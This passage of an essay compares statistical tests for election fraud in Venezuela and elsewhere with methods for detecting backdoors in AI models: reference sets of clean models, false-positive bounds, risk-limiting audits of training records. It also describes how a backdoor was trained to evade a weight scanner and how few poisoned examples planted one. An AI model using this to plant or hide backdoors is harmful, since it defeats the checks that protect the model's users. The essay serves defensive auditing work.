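Venezuela's voting machines produce direct evidence. Each machine gives every voter a paper receipt to check and put in a box. When voting closes, it prints a tally sheet, and party representatives receive copies. PBS's *AP review of vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt* says that Venezuelans have long considered these sheets the ultimate proof of a result. The opposition collected its copies, let voters look them up online and then released the scans.

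The tally sheets the opposition published cover about 82% of polling stations and give González 7.44 million votes (67%) and Maduro 3.39 million (30%). The CNE's second bulletin, with 97% of the sheets counted, gave González only 5.33 million. A candidate cannot lose votes as more sheets are counted, so one of the two sets of figures must be false. Even if all of the approximately 2.89 million people registered at the missing stations had voted for Maduro, he would have had only 6.27 million votes, still fewer than González.

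Unlike the round totals, these sheets can distinguish between the two explanations. If they are genuine, 51.2% was not the true percentage, and an employee's shortcut cannot explain the announcement.

The Venezuelan government says the scanned tally sheets published by the opposition are fake. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, argues that the receipts and tally sheets together all but rule out fabrication, because the government holds the evidence that would expose it. A UN panel examined a sample of the scans and found that they had the security features of official sheets, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (2024). Washington Post reporters compared hundreds of paper originals with the scans, found that they matched, and interviewed some of the people who had signed the originals.

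Two statistical checks support the opposition's figures. *Alta Vista PPA*, a report dated election day, describes the method for a parallel count from a sample of polling stations, so the researchers had little room to adapt it to the outcome. One of them later said that their data matched the opposition's. Mebane ran his eforensics model on the opposition's figures and found that there may be no fraudulent votes for González. That result would be weak evidence by itself, because carefully forged figures might pass the same test. Nobody can run the model on the official results, because the CNE has not published them by polling station.

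MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by a Colombian network of election observers, noted the missing sheets within a week of the vote. The CNE blamed a cyberattack but offered no evidence, and it cancelled three audits that could have tested the claim. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) concludes that the opposition's sheets show a clear victory for González, and refers to the "apparent falsification of the outcome". Its observers visited only 68 polling stations, but at all seven where they watched the count, party representatives received copies of the tally sheets. Although the sample is small, it shows how the opposition could have obtained genuine sheets.

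Venezuela's Supreme Court reviewed documents from the CNE and several parties and ratified Maduro's victory on 22 August. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *If Venezuelan Voting Tallies Could Talk* notes that the detailed results were not published. They were still unpublished in January 2026.

### The disputed referendum of 2004

Twenty years earlier, statisticians had argued over another Venezuelan vote without reaching agreement. In the August 2004 referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez from office, the official result was 59% for keeping him, while two exit polls by opposition groups had found 61% for removing him.

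Within three weeks of Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum, the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Roberto Rigobón presented what they considered statistical evidence of fraud. The Carter Center rejected it, as did Weisbrot, Rosnick and Tucker (2004) at CEPR, the think tank that later challenged the OAS over Bolivia. Jiménez (2011) reviewed the academic papers that followed in *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* and found that they also disagreed.

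The two exit polls differed significantly from the official result at about 60% of the 497 voting centres they covered. But Chávez's supporters may have refused to answer opposition pollsters. The authorities also extended voting from 4 p.m. to midnight, and his side campaigned hard for late voters. The two polls differed significantly from each other at eight of the 27 centres that both covered, so their errors went beyond ordinary sampling error. Jiménez still finds it hard to believe that random errors explain the whole gap.

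Two other researchers, Delfino and Salas, compared votes against Chávez with signatures on the petition that had led to the referendum. At computerised centres the ratio between the two was remarkably steady, and they concluded that somebody had made the results follow the signatures. Jiménez simulated honest voting and found a similar pattern.

Pericchi and Torres (2012) applied the second-digit test to elections in the United States, Puerto Rico and Venezuela. Only the electronic votes in the Venezuelan referendum clearly failed it. The manual votes passed, but they are an imperfect control because the manual centres were mostly remote and much smaller, which can also affect second digits.

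Jiménez built a better null model from the way officials assigned voters to machines. Within a voting centre, the last two digits of a voter's identity number determined the voter's machine. Unlike the surnames that Bolivian officials used, these digits are unrelated to politics, so machines in the same centre should differ only by chance. He found significant irregularities that favoured Chávez and described a scenario in which they could have changed the outcome. Other specialists who had tested the vote counts, including one working for the Carter Center, had found no evidence of fraud.

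The machines had printed a paper ballot for every voter, so a full recount could have answered the question. Jiménez considers a full audit the best way to reconcile the two sides, and statistics a substitute when a full audit is impossible. But the electoral council audited only 1% of the machines on the night of the vote, and critics objected that it chose the boxes with a program on its own computer. If somebody had altered one machine in five, a truly random sample of 150 boxes would almost certainly include some from those machines, but a sample whose selection the same people controlled might include none.

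## Standards for calibrating and validating an alarm

In a 2018 assessment of statistical tests for election fraud, published by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, Bochsler and three other experts write that there is no reliable "physics" of elections. Nobody can work out how an honest town will vote the way a casino can work out the odds of a fair roulette wheel from its construction. The null model in a fraud test therefore rests on assumptions about voters, and when the results don't fit the model, those assumptions may be wrong. Bochsler and colleagues conclude that only direct evidence, such as a rigorous audit against trustworthy paper records, can prove manipulation.

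AI teams also lack a theory that predicts what an untampered model's weights or answers should look like. But they can train more clean models and measure them, whereas nobody can hold extra honest elections to measure the digits in their results.

### Variety in the reference set

A reference set should vary in every way that benign cases do. Several of the earlier false alarms came from reference sets that were too uniform. Khilar's clean models all had the same learning rate, EleutherAI's detectors learned only from easy questions, and the OAS compared Bolivia's late votes with its early ones.

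To meet this standard, an AI team would list the settings that differ among the models it expects to scan, such as the learning rate, optimiser, data mix and type of fine-tuning, and train clean models across that range. It would then leave out one training recipe at a time, rebuild the reference set from the others, and check whether the omitted models trigger an alarm. This simulates receiving a model from an unfamiliar supplier.

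The variety of clean models tested matters more than their number. Suppose that one training recipe in ten causes a false alarm on every clean model it produces. A team that tests 300 clean models from a single recipe has a 90% chance of seeing no alarms. If it tests ten models from each of 30 recipes, the chance of missing the problem falls to 0.9^30, or about 4%.

A broad reference set makes real tampering easier to miss, because it widens the range of results that count as normal. The problem is worst when the threshold depends on the most extreme clean model. Khilar found this flaw in an earlier rule for choosing which layers to scan, where adding clean models could loosen the cutoff but never tighten it. Setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the clean scores avoids this. If a supplier states its training recipe, the team can also compare the model with clean ones made the same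 way, although the team would then want to check the stated recipe against the training logs.

### Decisions made before the results

Beber and Scacco had no published plan for their tests of the Iranian digits, CrowdStrike gave rates for only a few of its 121 wordings, and the OAS arbitrarily chose the 95% point in the Bolivian count. In each case, readers could not tell how many other results the analysts might have reported.

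*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* is a good model for validating an alarm. The paper developed its method on one set of fine-tuned models, fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building the test set, and then ran the experiment once. It allowed at most 9 alarms on 320 clean updates, because with 10 it could not have shown with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 5%.

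A plan should also state what each result will mean. Khilar ended every code notebook with such a statement, written before the results appeared. Several of the paper's negative findings came from results that Khilar had said would count against the method.

Statistical significance alone does not justify an alarm, because it depends on sample size. Bochsler and colleagues point out that two sets of results with identical digit frequencies can get different verdicts if one is larger. Suppose 10.5% of vote counts end in 7, instead of the expected 10%. Among 1,000 counts, this is half a standard error from the expected figure, but among 100,000 it is more than five. A few clerks who round carelessly could cause a difference that small. Tests of language models have the same problem, because a tester can run a prompt as often as the budget allows. The plan should therefore specify the smallest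 effect that warrants an alarm as well as a p-value.

Finally, the team should report every test it runs, including those that find nothing, because correcting for multiple testing requires the full count.

### How many clean models are enough?

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models. To find the highest false-positive rate that is reasonably compatible with this, one can ask which rate f would produce no alarms 5% of the time:

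(1 − f)^13 = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval serves as an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If no clean model raises an alarm, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean models tested, for larger samples. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no alarms, or about 470 with one alarm.

The table applies the upper limit to the repository described at the beginning, where 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors and the scanner detects 88% of those 10.

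| Clean models tested, no alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Precision at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |

Even if an alarm flags none of 300 clean models, more than nine in ten of the alarms it raises could therefore still be false at the 0.1% base rate assumed in the last column. Any reported precision should include the base rate used to calculate it, and a developer could report precision at several base rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

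For small models, the necessary testing is practical. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports that fine-tuning and checking 1,520 models took 38.5 hours on one workstation. At that pace, 300 clean models would take about eight hours. But these models had only 270 million parameters, and few teams could afford to fine-tune hundreds of very large ones. A team that can test only 20 clean models should report the confidence interval for its false-alarm rate, which would extend up to 14% even if none of them triggered an alarm.

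The confidence interval for a false-positive rate applies only to models like those in the test. If a team tests models from 30 training recipes and gets no alarms, it can say that fewer than about 10% of such recipes produce false alarms, no matter how many models it trained from each. The test should also include hard negatives, such as models with harmless hidden rules, and report the false-positive rate for them separately.

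### Testing the innocent explanations

Once an alarm has gone off, investigators need to know which innocent causes could have produced it. Bochsler and colleagues give the example of a polling centre with three stations. Candidate A wins two of them with 60.1% and 58.7%, but B wins the third with 55%. This looks suspicious if officials assigned voters to the stations at random. If they assigned them alphabetically, several large families who support B may all have voted at the third station. If that, rather than tampering, explains the result, the voter list should show those families together, and the same station should have leaned the same way in earlier elections.

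An AI team can write down such predictions before it looks any further. The table gives some for the innocent causes in earlier cases.

| Innocent explanation | Earlier case | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual training settings | Khilar's slowly trained models | A clean model with the same settings also raises an alarm |
| A natural trigger | Clean models in the TrojAI programme | The same search finds equally small and reliable triggers in clean models |
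| Unusual text | Deception probes applied to fiction | Honest text of the same kind scores as high |
| A biased measurement | CrowdStrike's AI judge | The score changes when only a place name in the finished code changes |
| A stray reward signal | OpenAI's goblins | A copy trained without the reward loses the habit |

Testing the last prediction requires an experiment in which the investigator changes only the suspected cause. Making several changes at once, as OpenAI did to stop the goblins, may end a habit without showing which change was responsible. It also helps to make an unrelated change in a control copy and check that the anomaly persists.

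AI investigators have a large advantage over election investigators because they can retrain a model without the suspected data, run it again on the same prompts and repeat the comparison with new random seeds. Ukraine repeated its 2004 runoff, but under closer observation and after weeks of political crisis, so fraud was not the only difference between the two votes. Outsiders who have only a model's weights lose part of this advantage because they lack the training data needed to retrain it.

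Election researchers have found partial substitutes. Bochsler and colleagues describe a study of Armenia by Susan Hyde, in which observers went to randomly selected polling stations and the opposition did worse at the stations without observers. Random selection makes it unlikely that different voters explain the gap, but the observers' presence may have changed how people voted. In another study, of a referendum in which some municipalities had destroyed ballots before a recount, researchers ran their tests separately on the municipalities where officials had followed the rules. Alarms there would have cast doubt on the tests. An AI team could do something similar by scanning copies of a model saved before the suspected tampering.

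Agreement between several tests is weak support for an alarm if one innocent cause can affect them all, as with the TrojAI teams' detectors. Bochsler and colleagues warn that differences in political strategy between districts can be such a cause in elections.

Investigators should also check how much the anomaly matters in practice. For an election, they should compare the number of doubtful votes with the winning margin. For a model, they should measure how often the behaviour occurs on realistic prompts and what harm it does. A striking internal score does not necessarily mean there is a present danger. Khilar's scanner, for example, found traces of a backdoor that no longer worked.

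Other people should be able to rerun the analysis as soon as the alarm becomes public, which they could not do in the Bolivian case. Khilar published notebooks that train every model in the study from a public base model, so others can check the results with a single ordinary graphics card.

### Three verdicts

A choice between "clean" and "tampered" forces investigators to say too much or too little. Three grades would match the evidence better.

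| Verdict | Evidence required | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | A test fixed in advance, with a measured false-positive rate, raised an alarm | Investigate, and name no cause |
| Unexplained after checks | The effect recurred in new data, and the innocent explanations on a published list failed their tests | Restrict the model's use and ask for its records |
| Tampering shown | Direct evidence identifies the alteration and shows that it was deliberate and unauthorised | Name the alteration, and whoever made it if the records show that |

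An alarm can also have an innocent explanation. Khilar's slowly trained models were anomalous only until they were rescaled. OpenAI's goblins also have an explanation, although it depends on the company's own data. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code can be called anomalous at most, because CrowdStrike has not published the comparisons that would test the innocent explanations.

The middle verdict depends on how many explanations the investigators thought of, so it should always come with a list of them. It covers a wide range of evidence. Russia's excess of whole-number percentages gets this verdict under Bochsler and colleagues' rule that only direct evidence proves manipulation. That rule is right for any single polling station, but it seems too strict for the country as a whole, where no innocent explanation accounts for the excess.

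Photographs of replaced ballot bags justify the strongest verdict in Vlasikha. Tally sheets justify it in Venezuela, where the alarm began with round totals. Reaching that verdict on Grok's altered prompt would require the record of changes, because so far only xAI has said that the change was unauthorised.

### Audits that begin with doubt

Analysts using a digit test assume that an election was honest and look for evidence against that. In a risk-limiting audit, officials instead assume that the announced winner lost, without assuming that anyone cheated. They examine randomly selected paper ballots until the sample provides strong evidence that the winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand.

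*Knowing It's Right, Part Two* (Morrell, 2019), a workbook for election officials, defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5%, if the outcome is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count that corrects it. The limit is not the probability that the certified winner is wrong, which also depends on how often the first count is wrong.

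The most efficient version is the ballot-level comparison audit. Officials draw ballots at random, read each one, and compare it with the voting machine's record of the same ballot. Suppose the machines report that the winner led by 10,000 votes among 100,000 ballots, a margin of 10 points. A ballot recorded for the winner but marked for the loser inflates this lead by two votes. To hand victory to the wrong candidate, the machines must therefore have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%. The chance that a random sample of n ballots contains none of them is at most:

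0.95^n

This falls below 5% at 59 ballots. The stopping rule that Lindeman and Stark (2012) give in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* requires slightly more, because it lets the audit continue after finding an error. Without any discrepancy, it becomes:

ballots needed = 2 × 1.039 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin

For a 5% risk limit and a 10-point margin, the required sample is about 62 ballots. The formula does not include the total number of ballots, so the same sample size would be enough for a town or a large country.

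Errors lengthen the audit. At a 10% risk limit and the same margin, the basic sample is 48 ballots. Each error that inflated the winner's lead by one vote adds 14 ballots, and each two-vote error adds 70. The audit can tolerate a few innocent mistakes, but a pattern of serious ones soon leads to a full count. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* describes an audit of 55 whole batches of ballots in 32 counties, which found seven discrepancies, the largest of which changed two votes. The state attributes discrepancies of this sort to human counting errors and unclear marks.

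Where machines keep no record of individual ballots, officials can use a ballot-polling audit, which relies only on the votes in the sample. The audit keeps a running likelihood ratio, the tool Tao applied to Venezuela's totals. If the winner reportedly has 60%, Lindeman and Stark test a slightly lower share, 59%, against a tie. The ratio starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 0.59/0.50 = 1.18, and each ballot for the opponent multiplies it by 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. At a 10% risk limit, the audit stops when the ratio passes 9.9.

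A ballot-polling audit takes more work in close contests. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), its sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, whereas a comparison audit's grows only with the inverse. For a 10-point margin and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect polling to take 480 ballots, ten times as many as a comparison audit.

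These guarantees hold against fraud as well as accident because the auditor supplies the randomness. A digit test depends on assumptions about how honest voters behave, but a risk-limiting audit depends only on a fair draw from a complete set of genuine ballots. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) lists what every such audit requires:

- paper ballots that the voters marked
- a manifest, which lists where all the ballots are and how many each container holds
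- random selection
- a secure chain of custody
- examination by people.

Morrell advises officials to commit to the machine records and the manifest before they draw the random numbers, so that nobody can correct only the ballots the audit will examine. Colorado rolls 20 ten-sided dice in public for the draw. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit may be "mere theater" if officials cannot show that the ballots are complete and unaltered.

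### What could serve as a model's ballots?

Among the records that training can leave, the nearest equivalents to ballots are the training examples, with a note of where each came from, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. A signed log of every example, setting and checkpoint would serve as the manifest.

In one possible audit, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log or files. An outside auditor then rolls dice to choose examples to read and sections of training to repeat. For each section, the auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor should also check that the final checkpoint is the model on sale, since somebody could have edited the weights after training ended.

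If an attacker had altered 5% of the sections, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, as in the election example. But a backdoor has no equivalent of a winning margin to set the minimum share of the training that an attacker must alter. If only one section in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 59 will include it just 6% of the time.

Poisoned examples can be too rare for a small random sample to catch. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, 200 poisoned examples among 5,400 were enough to plant a working backdoor. A random sample of 80 would probably include one. If 200 were also enough in a dataset of ten million, an auditor would have to read about 150,000 examples for the same chance. The auditor would also have to recognise a poisoned example, which may look like ordinary code with an unfamiliar web address, whereas election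 officials have rules for reading an unclear ballot. Rerunning the training cannot settle whether a model is clean in the way a full hand count settles who won an election, because the rerun would reproduce any backdoor that was in the original data.

The records also come from the organisation being examined. In an election, voters mark their own ballots and party representatives can watch the count, but outsiders rarely see a developer assemble its training data. A signature proves that a log hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't prove that the log was accurate. Independent records would help, such as a cloud provider's own log of the developer's computing jobs.

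Khilar expects the notebooks to reproduce the published figures exactly on the same hardware. On other hardware, small numerical differences can accumulate, so the auditor would need a null model and a reference set of honest reruns to decide how much difference is normal.

Many downloaded models have no records to sample. They resemble paperless voting machines, which Lindeman and Stark say nobody can audit in this way. Buyers can at least require records in important contracts. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's provenance, and monitoring the model while it runs.

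The comparison works best for a system prompt, which is short enough for an auditor to read in full rather than sample. The automatic publication that Willison recommended for Grok would supply the record, and signing each prompt would reveal later changes to that record.

### Investigating and accusing

Strict standards could let real tampering through. A backdoored model might stay in use while investigators train clean models and test innocent explanations, and a fraudulent election winner might take office during a similar delay.

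Using a single threshold for every response is dangerous because investigating and accusing have different consequences. Bochsler and colleagues write that a threshold should reflect the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and that analysts rarely choose one that way. In the repository example, a flagged model has a 1.7% chance of having a backdoor. Suppose a closer review costs $500 and would prevent $100,000 of damage if there is a backdoor. The review is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 500/100,000, or 0.5%, so the team should review every flagged model. It can also keep those models away from sensitive work during the review without accusing anyone.

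An accusation needs far more evidence. If wrongly accusing an honest supplier is 19 times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one, the probability of guilt should be at least 95%. Raising it from 1.7% to 95% takes further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,080. Three independent test results, each ten times as likely if the supplier is guilty, would fall just short with a combined ratio of 1,000, but one reliable record of the supplier adding poisoned examples could be enough.

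A second objection is that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any known test. Khilar tried this by adding the scanner's own score to the training objective, which penalised the traces the scanner detects. The scanner had correctly identified a trigger word in both of the designs tested, but now it failed in both, at every strength of penalty. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. Khilar did only one training run for each combination of design and penalty strength. Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical examination of the weights would reveal.

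Election fraudsters can adapt in the same way. Bochsler and colleagues cite a study by Kirill Kalinin and Walter Mebane of Russian election results in which the average second and last digits almost exactly matched the values expected under the standard tests. Kalinin and Mebane considered the match too close to be natural and suggested that the fraudsters had left it as a deliberate signature.

A team can fix its test in advance without helping an attacker if it publishes a hash of the plan and reveals the plan itself only after the scan. The TrojAI evaluators similarly kept their test models secret. The test will not stay secret if the team uses it for years, however, and passing a scan should never count as proof that a model is clean. Random audits of training records are harder to evade, because an attacker who knows the whole method still can't predict which records the auditor will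 draw. An attacker who controls the records could forge them, but would have to do so before the developer commits to the log, and the forgeries would have to survive a rerun of any section the auditor chooses.
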